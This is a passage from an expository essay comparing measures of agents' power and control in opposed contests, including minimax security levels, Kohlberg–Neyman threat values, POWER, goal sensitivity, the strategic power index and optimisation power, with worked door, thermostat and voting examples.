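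This argument is stronger than the one for the Shapley share, which needed an axiom to divide the interaction effect equally, because here there is no interaction effect to divide. If we use security levels as coalition worths, the worths in the door example are 0 for neither agent, 0.4 for the opener, 0.6 for the blocker and 1 for both. The interaction effect is therefore 1 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 = 0. By the minimax theorem, it is zero in every two-player game with a fixed total.

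But the quantity being divided has changed. In the door example, it is now the total probability of the two possible results, which would be 1 even if both people had stayed at home. The security levels also depend on options that nobody used. If the blocker could have used the chair, the levels would be 0.1 and 0.9, even on a day when the blocker only leaned.

Except in contests that one side wins and the other loses, turning security levels into shares requires choosing a scale from the worst result to the best. In the original room, the heater can guarantee at least 22 degrees and the cooler at most 22. The minimax theorem fixes that temperature but not the zero point of the scale. On a scale from 12 to 30 degrees, the heater has secured 10 of the 18 degrees, or 56 per cent, and the cooler has secured 44 per cent. Now suppose the heater's owner could also open a window on a freezing day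 and let the room fall to 2 degrees. The owner would never do this, and both security levels stay at 22 degrees, but on a scale from 2 to 30 the heater's share rises to 20/28, or 71 per cent.

### Threats that also hurt the one who makes them

Many opponents have some interests in common. A strike, for example, costs both the workers and the firm. The total payoff then isn't fixed, and the two security levels may add up to much less than the agents could obtain together.

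Kohlberg and Neyman build on a proposal that John Nash made in 1953. They assume that payoffs are like money, so one player can pay the other. Each player first declares what it will do if negotiations fail. If they both carried out these threats, they would get π₁ and π₂. They then agree to act so that their joint payoff is as large as possible, call this s, and divide the gain over π₁ + π₂ equally. The first player ends up with

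π₁ + ½(s − π₁ − π₂) = ½s + ½(π₁ − π₂),

and the second with ½s − ½(π₁ − π₂). The threats matter only through the difference π₁ − π₂, which one player wants to raise and the other wants to lower. That contest has a fixed total of zero, so the minimax theorem applies to it. If δ is the difference the first player can guarantee, the two positions are worth ½s + ½δ and ½s − ½δ.

At the original door, s = 1 and δ = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the formula gives 0.4 and 0.6 again. It gives something new only when the total can vary, as in this example from Kohlberg and Neyman (player 1's payoff comes first):

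| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Player 1 goes down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the players don't bargain, player 1 goes up and player 2 goes left, for payoffs of 1 and 5. But player 1 can threaten to go down, which would make the difference between the payoffs zero. Player 1 can't guarantee a better difference, since going up leaves it 2 or 4 behind player 2. With s = 6 and δ = 0, each position is worth 3, so player 2 should pay player 1 two units to go up.

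Now suppose that player 1 loses one unit by going down when player 2 goes left, so the payoffs there are −1 and 0. Player 1 can still guarantee itself 1 by going up, and player 2 can still guarantee only 0, so the security levels haven't changed. But the best difference player 1 can guarantee is now −1. The positions are worth 2.5 and 3.5, because player 1 now loses more by carrying out the threat.

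A method that uses only security levels gives the same result in both versions. The coalition worths are 1 for player 1 alone, 0 for player 2 alone and 6 for both together, so the Shapley shares are 3.5 and 2.5. These shares give player 1 too much credit, because the method counts both going up to protect player 1's payoff and going down to hold player 2 to zero, although player 1 can't do both at once.

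Kohlberg and Neyman argue that player 1's threat matters when the players bargain, even though player 1 would lose by carrying it out. They accept that the threat is not credible when the players simply compete, and that it then has no effect on the result. Their values therefore describe a negotiated settlement and may not describe what would happen between opponents who can't make agreements.

### Averaging threat power over groups

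With more players, Kohlberg and Neyman ask what each group could do against everyone else. The threat power δ(S) of a group S is the largest difference between its own total payoff and the others' total payoff that it can guarantee, if each side acts as a single player. By the minimax theorem, the threat power of the others is −δ(S). The value of player i's position among n players is

γᵢ = (1/n) × (δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ),

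where δᵢ,ₖ is the average threat power of all groups of k players that include i. With two players this is ½δ(1) + ½δ(1, 2), which is Nash's solution.

The formula is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Four adapt Shapley's axioms to games in which players choose strategies. The fifth, balanced threats, requires every player's value to be zero when every group has zero threat power. *Games of Threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2018) had already derived this average from Shapley-like axioms, starting from the threat powers, and the later paper shows that this starting point is justified.

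The main step compares two games, with each group having the same threat power in both. Kohlberg and Neyman construct a third game with the opposite threat powers and let the players play it alongside each of the first two. In both combinations the threat powers cancel, so the balanced threats axiom makes every player's value zero. By additivity, a player's value in each of the first two games is the negative of its value in the third. A player's value therefore depends only on the threat powers, and the other axioms fix it for simple games from which one can build any pattern of threat powers. It also follows that no player gets less than its security level.

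Without the axiom of balanced threats, the remaining axioms would also allow the values based on security levels, which were 3.5 and 2.5 in the example above. Someone who thinks that the harm a threat does to the agent making it shouldn't matter could reject this axiom. Kohlberg and Neyman prove that the two methods agree whenever the total payoff is fixed, so the choice makes no difference for wholly opposed agents.

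The formula gives credit to two blockers who could each hold the door shut alone, whereas removing one agent at a time does not. Suppose the opener gets 1 if the door opens, and each blocker gets ½ if it stays shut. The opener alone has a threat power of −1, the opener and one blocker together have 0, and all three together have 1. The opener's value is the average of these, (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0, and each blocker's value is ½.

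A player with no choices can still change how the others divide the total. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, players 1 and 2 each choose between two options, and player 3 chooses nothing. All three players get 2 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. The values are 2²⁄₉, 2²⁄₉ and 1⁵⁄₉ rather than 2 each, because player 3 gives the others part of its payoff so that they don't carry out threats that would hurt it. Without player 3, the other two would get 2 each.

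Kohlberg and Neyman also use the formula to estimate how much officials could extract in bribes. Suppose many applicants each have a project worth 1, and an official must approve all the projects or none. The official's position is worth about a quarter of the total. If two officials must both approve, so that each has a veto the other can't override, their positions are together worth about 42 per cent. If either one's approval is enough, they are together worth only a twelfth.

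### Contests that go on for many rounds

*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) extends threat power to stochastic games, in which the players' actions affect both their immediate payoffs and the situation they face next. One of the two natural ways to do this is to have each group play the whole game against the others, find its long-run threat power, and then average as before. The other is to treat each situation as a separate one-round game whose payoffs include the value of what comes next.

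The methods give the same result for two players but can give different results for three. In one example, player 1 decides whether to stay where everyone gets 0 or move to a position that gives players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 1, −2 and 1 in every round, with each round counting half as much as the one before. Long-run threats give the three players 4/3, −5/3 and 1/3, while one-round threats give them 5/4, −7/4 and 1/2. Player 3 gets less with long-run threats because players 1 and 2 could together threaten to stay forever.

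The experiments used small games in which the players had some common interests. In one, three players had to cross a grid without getting in each other's way, and player B started closest to its goal. Under both methods, the other two paid B to wait, but the payments were 32 each with long-run threats and about 44 with one-round threats. In a 12-player game, the researchers sampled 3,000 groups instead of checking all 4,096. This cut the computing time by more than a third, with average maximum errors of 0.33 for long-run threats and 0.13 for one-round threats.

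Such disagreements don't arise when the two agents are wholly opposed, because both methods then give the minimax value of the whole contest, however many rounds it has.

### What an agent could gain from the other's mistakes

Security levels assume that the opponent does its worst. Real opponents make mistakes, so an agent facing a weak opponent could achieve more than its security level. A measure called POWER takes this into account. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 post by Stavrianos and Alex Turner, defines it by holding the other players' strategies fixed. A player's POWER is the highest expected payoff it could get by choosing its own action, averaged over the goals it might have. If its goal is known, this is the payoff from its best response.

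Suppose the players' payoffs always add up to c. Stavrianos and Turner prove that their POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. With known goals, the proof takes two lines:

1. Each player's POWER is at least its actual expected payoff, because it could carry on as before, so the sum is at least c.
2. The sum equals c only if nobody could do better by changing alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

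In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point to the second if they don't. If both always play heads, the first player gets 1 and the second could get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWER adds up to 2, although their payoffs always add up to 0. If both choose at random with equal chances, neither can expect more than 0 from any choice, so their POWER adds up to 0.

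The same thing happens in the door example. When the opener pushes and the blocker leans, their POWER is 0.4 and 0.6. If the blocker stays away by mistake, the opener's POWER rises to 1, but the blocker's remains 0.6 because it could still have leaned. The sum is now 1.6 because the 0.6 that the blocker gave up is counted in both agents' POWER. The agents' POWER values add up to the total only at equilibrium, where, in a two-player game, they equal the security levels.

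In a comment on the post, Adam Shimi objected that the result seemed obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had at first expected the sum to always be constant, and didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos proposed it. He also valued having a proof of the intuitive idea that, past some point, one agent can gain power only if others with opposed goals lose it. Shimi then became somewhat more positive about the work. The proof is easy, but the result corrects a natural mistake, because the amounts that opponents could each have achieved usually add up to more than there is to share.

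Another commenter found it odd that total POWER is higher when everyone plays badly, and suggested using each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would be misleading. When the blocker stays away from the door, the opener's share would be 1/1.6, or 62.5 per cent, and the blocker's would be 37.5 per cent, even though the opener is certain to get in.

### A door that nobody controls

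Suppose another door has a faulty electric latch and opens with probability 0.4 whatever the opener and the blocker do. The opener can guarantee a 0.4 chance that it opens, and the blocker a 0.6 chance that it stays shut. Neither person has any control over this door, yet the security levels, the values based on threat power and the POWER of each player are all the same as at the original door.

This isn't a problem for Kohlberg and Neyman, because they describe their value as the economic worth of a position. A 40 per cent chance of winning should sell for the same price whether it comes from the seller's strength or a faulty latch, so it is a mistake to read the position's worth as a measure of control.

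The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished luck from decisiveness in 1980. Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote his definitions in *Power and Luck*. An actor's luck is its chance of success if it makes no effort, and its decisiveness is how much making an effort adds to that chance. If we take "making no effort" to mean staying away while the other person carries on, we can compare the faulty door with the original door and the draughty door. The draughty door opened with probability 0.05 when only the blocker was there, 0.8 when only the opener was there, and 0.4 when both were.

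| | Opener's luck | Opener's decisiveness | Blocker's luck | Blocker's decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original door | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Draughty door | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Faulty latch | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

In every row, luck and decisiveness add up to 0.4 for the opener and 0.6 for the blocker. The security levels show only these sums, not how much of each comes from luck and how much from decisiveness.

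On Barry's account, an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome, so power isn't the same as decisiveness in a single contest. An opener who could also get past a stronger blocker would be more powerful than one who couldn't, even if both had a 0.4 chance against this one. Keith Dowding, another political theorist, defined power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all the situations that differ from the actual one only in what other people want. This definition doesn't by itself exclude luck, because at the faulty door the opener would have a 0.4 chance in all of these situations.

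Measuring how much harm an opponent could do doesn't distinguish the doors either. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) measures one agent's power over another by how far it could lower the other's reward by acting against it for one step. If all its actions have the same effect, its power is zero, which is right for the faulty latch. But the measure also gives zero at the original door, because the opener and the blocker are already doing each other as much harm as they can. Li and Dennis designed it for teams, to show how much damage a helpful member could do by turning hostile.

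### Whether one can subtract the luck

Subtracting each agent's luck from its security level leaves 0 and 0 for the faulty latch, and 0.4 and 0.6 for the original door. But the results depend on what "making no effort" means. If the blocker at the original door would otherwise have stood idly in the doorway, the door would have stayed shut with probability 0.3. The blocker's luck is then 0.3 instead of 0, and subtracting it from 0.6 leaves only 0.3.

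This is again a choice of reference case. When both agents play their best, the subtraction leaves the size of each agent's but-for contribution. These contributions no longer have to add up to a fixed total, because the subtraction brings back the interaction effect that the minimax theorem had removed. In the draughty door example, they are 0.35 and 0.4, a total of 0.75.

Measuring both agents against the same baseline doesn't separate their contributions. If nobody is at the draughty door, it opens with probability 0.1 and stays shut with probability 0.9. Subtracting these probabilities from the security levels leaves +0.3 for the opener and −0.3 for the blocker. Because the total is fixed, the two remainders are always equal and opposite, so they measure only how far the contest moved the outcome.

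Researchers who study games of chance and skill have met the same problem. It has practical consequences, because the law in many places treats the two kinds of game differently. Dreef (2005), in *Skill and Strategy in Games*, compares beginners, players who play optimally, and imaginary players who also know the results of chance events in advance. Erdmann (2010), in *The Characterization of Chance and Skill in Games*, gives the resulting formula for relative skill:

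(optimal player's gain − beginner's gain) / (imaginary player's gain − beginner's gain).

The baseline here is a beginner. Suppose the blocker always leans. An optimal opener then gets in with probability 0.4, a beginner who never pushes with probability 0, and a beginner who pushes half the time with probability 0.2. The optimal opener's advantage is 0.4 over the first beginner and 0.2 over the second. The ratio is 1 either way, because knowing in advance whether the blocker's foot will slip can't improve on always pushing. Opening the door would therefore count as pure skill, even though a slip of the foot decides the result.

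Erdmann mainly objects that the balance between chance and skill depends strongly on who is playing, so comparing three types of player is incomplete. Erdmann's own measure, which compares the influence of individual moves and chance events, gives different results for different players. This makes sense for describing a particular match, but it means the rules of a contest alone don't determine how much of the result is luck.

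Treating everything an agent gets without trying as luck can also overlook what the agent did earlier. Suppose the blocker installed the faulty latch last year because it would keep the door shut more often than not. The blocker now has a 0.6 chance of success without doing anything more, because of that earlier choice. Lukes and Haglund make a similar objection to Dowding, who describes capitalists as "systematically lucky" because society's structure often gives them what they want without their having to act. They reply that capitalists constrain politicians by carrying on their normal business, and that political choices created and maintain the arrangements that favour them. Dowding (2003), in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, had defended the idea of systematic luck against criticism from Barry, arguing that his own definitions produce fewer anomalies and suit empirical research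 better.

In the latch example, how much of the blocker's 0.6 is luck depends on when we say the contest began. If it began today, all of it is luck. If it began before the blocker installed the latch, some of it is the blocker's doing, and how much depends on how the door would have behaved with the old latch.

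## Changing each agent's goal and watching the outcome

One way to look for an agent's control is to change its goal, let everyone respond, and record how far the outcome moves. If the opener at the original door came to prefer it shut, they would stay away, and the chance of the door opening would fall from 0.4 to 0. At the door with the faulty latch, changing the opener's or the blocker's goal would make no difference. If the agent has a target, such as the setting on a thermostat, a small shift in the target is enough. The agent's goal sensitivity is the change in the outcome divided by that shift.

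Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, proposed this as a measure of power in committees and legislatures. If λᵢ is the outcome that player i likes best, and x* is the outcome when all the players act rationally on their preferences, the player's power is

∂x*/∂λᵢ.

A player scores 1 if the outcome moves exactly with its ideal point, and 0 if the outcome doesn't move. We compare against a case where the player wants something slightly different, so we don't have to decide what it would mean for the player to be absent or idle.

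### Two controllers pulling on one quantity

Suppose two controllers act on a quantity x. One pulls it towards a target a and the other towards a target b, and each pulls in proportion to the distance between x and its target. If their strengths are k₁ and k₂, x comes to rest where the pulls cancel:

k₁(a − x) + k₂(b − x) = 0, so x = (k₁a + k₂b)/(k₁ + k₂).

If two agents have strengths of 3 and 1 and targets of 30 and 10 degrees, the room settles at (90 + 10)/4 = 25 degrees. Raising the first agent's target by one degree warms the room by 0.75 degrees, and raising the second's by one degree warms it by 0.25. These sensitivities add up to 1.

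They add up to 1 in any system where shifting both targets by the same amount shifts the outcome by that amount too. Write the outcome as x*(a, b) and suppose that, for every small t,

x*(a + t, b + t) = x*(a, b) + t.

If x* is smooth, differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 0 gives ∂x*/∂a + ∂x*/∂b = 1. The same argument works for any number of agents.

A real room also loses heat to its surroundings. Suppose this acts like a third pull, towards 20 degrees, with a strength of 1. The room now settles at (90 + 10 + 20)/5 = 24 degrees. The two controllers' sensitivities are 0.6 and 0.2, and the environment accounts for the remaining 0.2.

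| | First controller | Second controller | Environment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 30° | 10° | 20° | |
| Strength | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Goal sensitivity | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| But-for contribution | +9° | −3.5° | – | +5.5° |
| Effect of wanting its target instead of 20° | +6° | −2° | – | +4° |

Without the controllers, the room would be at 20 degrees, so there are 4 degrees to divide. The but-for contributions add up to 5.5 because the two controllers' effects are not additive. The sensitivities still add up to 1, and they can be used to divide the 4 degrees. If the first controller's goal had been 20 degrees instead of 30, the room would have been at 18, a difference of 0.6 × 10 = 6 degrees. The same change of goal to 20 gives −2 for the second controller. But a controller with a goal of 20 degrees isn't neutral, because it resists any cooling below 20.

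The sensitivities also meet the requirement about regrouping. If the first controller is treated as two controllers of strength 1.5 with the same target, each scores 0.3 and the second controller still scores 0.2. But the sensitivities don't show direction, since both are positive even though the controllers pull opposite ways. One has to compare each target with the outcome to see which controller was pushing it up and which was pushing it down.

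If both controllers become ten times as strong, each pulls between eight and eleven times as hard, but the room only warms from 24 to about 24.9 degrees. Their sensitivities rise to 0.73 and 0.24, while the environment's falls to 0.02. So the two opposing controllers together have more control over the room and the weather has less, but the temperature barely reflects this shift.

An agent can have a high sensitivity without contributing anything to the result. In the earlier example without the environment, the room settled at 25 degrees. If we add a third controller with a target of 25 and a strength of 4, the room stays at 25 and the new controller exerts no pull, so its but-for contribution is zero. Yet its sensitivity is ½, the highest of the three, because it would pull hard if its target were different. Goal sensitivity therefore measures how much an agent could change the outcome,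 but it is a poor measure of how much of the outcome is due to that agent.

Adding up to 1 doesn't make the division unique either. Suppose the quantity is a budget, one faction wants 30 million pounds and the other wants 10 million, and with the same strengths they settle on 25 million. In pounds, the sensitivities are 0.75 and 0.25. In percentages, they are 0.9 and 0.1, because raising the first faction's target by 1 per cent raises the budget by 0.9 per cent, and raising the second's by 1 per cent raises it by 0.1 per cent. These also add up to 1, since raising both targets by 1 per cent raises the budget by 1 per cent. The first faction's share of the control is therefore 75 per cent if changes are measured in pounds and 90 per cent if they are measured in percentages.

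### When small changes give strange answers

The two-controller model assumes that each controller always has some force in reserve. In the original room, neither device does, because both run at full power, and the temperature is 22 degrees. Suppose the heater's thermostat is set to 30 and the cooler's to 10. Moving either setting by a degree leaves both devices at full power and the temperature unchanged, so both score zero, even though the heater is adding 10 degrees and the cooler is removing 8. If the weather gets a degree warmer, the room does too, so the environment scores 1.

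Agents that are wholly opposed are usually in this position, because neither has a target within reach that we could shift.

Napel and Widgrén also define sensitivity to a player's actions, which here would mean shifting the heater's output instead of its target. A weak device then gets the same score as a strong one, because an extra degree's worth of heating or cooling always moves this room by one degree. They also mention a measure based on large changes, the range between the highest and lowest outcomes a player could bring about while the others act as they did. If each device can only be on or off, its range is the size of its but-for contribution.

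Majority voting gives a different kind of extreme result. Suppose three voters choose a number between 0 and 1, their ideal points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and any of them can make proposals. The outcome is the middle voter's ideal point, 0.5. If that ideal point moves slightly, the outcome moves by the same amount, so the middle voter scores 1. Slight changes to the other two ideal points have no effect, so those voters score 0, even though all three votes count equally. A large enough change to either one would affect the outcome. For example, if the first voter's ideal point moved from 0.2 to 0.6, the outcome would be 0.6.

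Napel and Widgrén accept these scores as a description of one decision. To judge the voting rule itself, they average the scores over all the preferences the voters might have. If the three ideal points are independent and follow the same distribution, each voter is equally likely to be in the middle, so each has an average score of 1/3.

A score can also be greater than 1. In another of their examples, a chair makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to five voters, four of whom must accept it. If the proposal fails, the result is 0. The chair therefore needs the vote of the voter with the second-lowest ideal point, but not of the voter with the lowest. Suppose the second-lowest ideal point is 0.3 and the chair's is 0.9. That voter likes 0.6 exactly as much as 0, so the chair proposes 0.6. If the voter's ideal point were 0.31, the chair could propose 0.62. The voter therefore scores 2 and the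 chair scores 0, even though the chair got the voters to accept twice what this voter wanted.

The scores no longer add up to 1 because the fallback result stays fixed at 0 when the ideal points move. Raising the fallback to 0.01 would lower the highest result the voter accepts from 0.6 to 0.59, so the fallback has a sensitivity of −1. Including it brings the total from 2 back to 1. When all the ideal points are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chair's average score is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15. The five voters together have 0.75, slightly more than the chair, and the fallback has −0.375.

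Another difficulty is that agents may act on exaggerated targets. Suppose the owners of the first two controllers can set their dials anywhere from 5 to 35 degrees, there is no environment, and the strengths are still 3 and 1. The first owner wants 26 degrees and the second wants 10. The second owner turns the dial down to 5, and the first responds by setting the other dial to 33, so the room is at (99 + 5)/4 = 26 degrees. The first owner scores 1 because it gets the temperature it wants and would still do so if its target changed slightly. The second owner scores 0. If the first owner wants 30 degrees instead, both dials end up at their limits, the room only reaches 27.5 degrees, and both owners score 0.

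In all these cases, the dials still have sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.25. Which figures to use depends on whether the agent is the controller alone or the controller together with its owner. We have been counting the owner as part of the agent, so the relevant goal is what the owner wants, and that goal's sensitivity can jump from 1 to 0 even though the machines haven't changed.

### Scoring agents by how close they get to their goals

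Another way to include goals in a measure of power is to measure how close the outcome usually comes to what each agent wants. Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed such a measure, the strategic power index, in 1999. They wanted to compare institutions such as the European Commission, which proposes laws, and the Council, which accepts or rejects them. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg point out in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (2011) that voting indices that treat the Commission and five Council members as six equal vetoes give each 1/6 of the power, which ignores the advantage of choosing the proposal.

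To calculate the index, we work out the outcome for every combination of goals the players might have and find the average distance Δᵢ between the outcome and player i's ideal point. We then do the same for an outsider who has preferences but no say, which gives Δ_d. The index is

(Δ_d − Δᵢ)/Δ_d.

A player who always gets exactly what it wants scores 1, and a player who does no better than the outsider scores 0.

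Napel and Widgrén object in *Strategic Power Revisited* (2002) that this measures success, which may be due to luck. They describe three voters choosing between −1, 0 and 1 by majority, where 0 is the status quo. The first voter always wants 0, and the other two are equally likely to want any of the three. The first voter's average distance from the outcome is 2/9 and the others' is 4/9, so the first voter gets the highest score. If we take away the first voter's vote and let the status quo win ties, every outcome stays the same, so the first voter still gets the highest score.

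They also give the real example of Luxembourg, which had too few votes in the Council under the Treaty of Rome ever to be decisive. The index would still have shown it as powerful, because it largely agreed with Belgium and the Netherlands.

Napel and Widgrén's example with opposed goals matters more here. All the players but one always agree. If they want λ, a number between 0 and 1, the last player wants 1 − λ. The outcome is always what the majority wants. The average distance between the last player's goal and the outcome is ½, compared with 1/3 for an outsider with independent preferences, so the last player's index is −½. Napel and Widgrén think a negative value makes sense for a measure of success, because the player does worse than the outsider. It would be odd for a measure of power, because it would mean that the player has less than no power.

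Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that the index is meant for situations where nothing is known about anyone's preferences, so all goals should be independent and evenly spread. Luck then averages out. They say the counterexamples break this rule by fixing one voter's goal or linking the goals of several players. A theorem by Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover partly supports them. In simple yes-or-no votes on random proposals, with independent preferences, the index equals a constant times the probability of casting a decisive vote, so success and influence rise together.

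But the goals of opposed agents are not independent. Suppose the two controllers have strengths 3 and 1, there is no environment, and each target can be anywhere from 10 to 30 degrees. The targets are either independent or always opposite, so that when one is 27 degrees the other is 13.

| | First controller's index | Second controller's index | Goal sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent goals | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
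| Opposite goals | 0.54 | −0.38 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

The machines are identical in both rows, so the second controller has not become weaker. Its index falls below zero because its goals are now further from its opponent's. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg's defence protects the index by excluding the second row, along with every other contest between opponents.

### Whether power can depend on what an agent wants

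Some critics reject both measures because they think a measure of an agent's power shouldn't refer to the agent's goals. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, define power as a general ability to affect outcomes. They conclude that it depends only on the rules and the available moves, which game theorists call the game form, not on how much the players like the results.

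Their essay, also a chapter of Braham's *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (2004), gives the example of a committee that can act only if A and at least one of B and C agree. A can make a final offer to either of them, and both know that A will turn to the other if they refuse. Each would therefore accept almost nothing, and Napel and Widgrén had concluded that B and C have practically no power. Braham and Holler answer that B can still refuse and merely prefers not to, just as Robinson Crusoe can watch an opera on his laptop even if he would always rather read *Treasure Island*.

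Braham and Holler add that we don't normally speak of an ability to want things, and that having an ability is different from using it. Salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. If a phobia makes an action psychologically impossible for somebody, they say the action was never among that person's options, so the phobia changes the game form and the rule still holds.

Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that other people respond to what they think we want, which changes what we can do. Their example is the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, whose oil money could buy more or less depending on what other governments thought he meant to do with imported parts and chemicals. Similarly, if the blocker leans on the door only to keep out thieves, someone it takes for a courier gets in with probability 1, while an equally strong person it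 takes for a thief gets in with probability 0.4.

Braham and Holler have a possible answer to this case, because their argument is deliberately limited to the preferences of the player whose power we are measuring. They could say that the courier and the thief have the same moves and differ only in how the blocker treats them. But then the thief's 0.4 depends on more than the thief's moves, and calculating a number for this particular contest requires including what the blocker believes about the thief's goal.

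Napel and Widgrén also argue that saying who has power is easier than saying how much. For example, plutonium and the xenon isotope that hospitals use in lung scans can both cause cancer, but plutonium is far more dangerous. A measure of power has to combine many possible situations, and they think it should give more weight to the likely ones and none to those that rational players would never bring about. They see no clear line between a phobia so strong that it removes an option and an aversion that only makes the option unattractive. Someone who never takes the lift may be claustrophobic or may just want the exercise, and there are many degrees in between.

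The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Napel and Widgrén agree that power concerns outcomes and not how much anyone enjoys them, and they suspect that Braham and Holler are really criticizing the strategic power index, which ties power to satisfaction. They also accept that a measure without preferences works well for large elections, where one person's wishes hardly affect how others vote. Braham and Holler responded in *Power and Preferences Again* (2005), which the *Journal of Theoretical Politics* printed directly after Napel and Widgrén's reply.

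Braham and Holler's own explanation of ability includes a change of goal. Roughly, a player has power over an outcome if wanting that outcome would lead it to act, and the outcome would then follow but would not have followed otherwise. Making large changes to a player's goal is a reasonable way to test for this. It would show, for instance, that the blocker can let the opener in, although it never wants to. But on their view, a player's actual goal must not determine how much power it has. The median voter scores 1 and the others 0 only because of where their ideal points lie, whereas Braham and Holler would say that three people with equal votes have equal power.

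Schmidtchen and Steunenberg think the definition of power should depend on the question being asked, and that it is a mistake to look for one true meaning. They describe three legislators who vote one after another on raising their own pay. Each wants the raise but would prefer to be seen voting against it. The first votes against, knowing that the other two will then have to vote in favour to get the money. Counting decisive votes makes the three equal, although going first is clearly an advantage. The order of voting is part of the game form, so Braham and Holler can take it into account. But the advantage appears only once we know what the others want. If they didn't want the raise, the first legislator's vote against it would help to defeat it.

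## Measuring each side's optimisation in bits or in variance

To find an agent's goal sensitivity, we have to work out what everyone would do if that agent wanted something else. Optimisation power requires only the agent's actual goal, the outcome, and a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the optimisation we are trying to measure. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky adds up the default probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one reached and takes the logarithm of the reciprocal:

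optimisation power = −log₂(default probability of doing at least this well).

A result scores 2 bits if one that good would happen by default one time in four, and 10 bits if it would happen one time in 1,024.

Suppose a machine shows a whole number from 1 to 16, each equally likely if nobody interferes. One agent, the raiser, wants a high number, and the other, the lowerer, wants a low one. Both interfere, and the machine shows 8. For the raiser, nine of the 16 numbers are at least as good as 8, so it scores −log₂(9/16) = 0.83 bits. For the lowerer, eight are at least as good, so it scores 1 bit. If either could have reached its favourite number without an opponent, it would have scored 4 bits.

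Both scores are below the average expected by chance. An agent that wants a high number but does nothing to get it scores 1.23 bits on average if nobody else interferes. This average is above zero because only the worst possible outcome scores zero. The result also doesn't show whether two strong agents cancelled each other out or two weak ones did nothing. Yudkowsky describes the bits as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimisers, and an 8 isn't surprising.

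A comment under *How to measure optimisation power*, a blog post on the same problem, points out that an agent's score drops close to zero if competent agents are trying to stop it from reaching its goal. This is true if the opponents win. If the machine had shown 1, the raiser would have scored 0 and the lowerer 4. Another comment suggests putting several optimisers in a room and seeing which one is left, or whose goal the room satisfies. This could rank the agents, but it wouldn't show how much control the loser had.

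### Why neither default is neutral

To score each agent, we could instead compare the outcome with what the other agent would have achieved alone. Suppose the lowerer alone would have left the number at 8 or more with probability 1/1024. The raiser then scores 10 bits instead of 0.83. If the raiser is less reliable and, acting alone, would have left the number at 8 or less with probability 1/8, the lowerer scores 3 bits.

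These scores give each agent credit for overcoming its opponent, which scores against the uniform default did not. But the raiser now scores more than three times as much as the lowerer, although it is less reliable when acting alone. Its score is high because its opponent is so reliable. Using the same default for both agents doesn't help, because we have to choose which agent acts in that default. If the default is the lowerer acting alone, the raiser still scores 10 bits and the lowerer scores at most 0.0014.

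When both agents are left out, which seems fairer, the scores depend on which outcomes would have been likely without them. Suppose the undisturbed machine could show any whole number from −15 to 16 with equal probability. If the agents act as before and the machine shows 8, the raiser's score rises from 0.83 to 1.83 bits and the lowerer's falls from 1 to 0.42. The scores change because the extra numbers are all below 8, so they count as worse outcomes for the raiser and better ones for the lowerer.

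Even with one agent, it can be hard to choose the default. Yudkowsky gave the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a strange city. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To measure the friend's optimisation power, we might compare the journey with one that takes random turns. *Meaning and Agency*, quoted in a comment on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's *Optimisation Measures* (2023), calls this baseline rather artificial. To construct it, you have to forget that the driver is an agent while keeping your other beliefs, which requires already knowing where the agent is. With two opponents, you also have to decide whether to forget that one or both of them are agents.

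Yudkowsky also suggests comparing a plan with all the possible plans, which avoids removing anyone. Suppose the opener pushes and the blocker can stand idle, lean or wedge a chair under the handle. Two of these three options are at least as good for the blocker as leaning, so leaning scores −log₂(2/3) = 0.58 bits. The chair, the best of the three, scores 1.58. But adding worse options to the list always raises the score of an agent's best option, even if the agent would never consider them. The score also doesn't measure how much difference the options make. If the chair lowered the chance of the door opening only slightly more than leaning did, it would still score a full bit more.

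### What a good measure should satisfy

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure of optimisation that would be as useful as Claude Shannon's measure of information. They start with a default distribution p, the distribution q that the agent actually brings about, and a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number. They then list the properties they want:

- **Continuity:** a tiny change in p, q or u shouldn't make the score jump.
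- **Scaling:** multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number shouldn't change the score.
- **Translation:** adding the same number to all the utilities shouldn't change it either.
- **Zero for no change:** the score should be zero if expected utility is the same under p and q.
- **Monotonicity:** higher expected utility should always give a higher score.
- **Averaging:** the score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its possible results.
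- **Interesting and not weird:** the score should offer insights that expected utility doesn't, without depending on irrelevant details.

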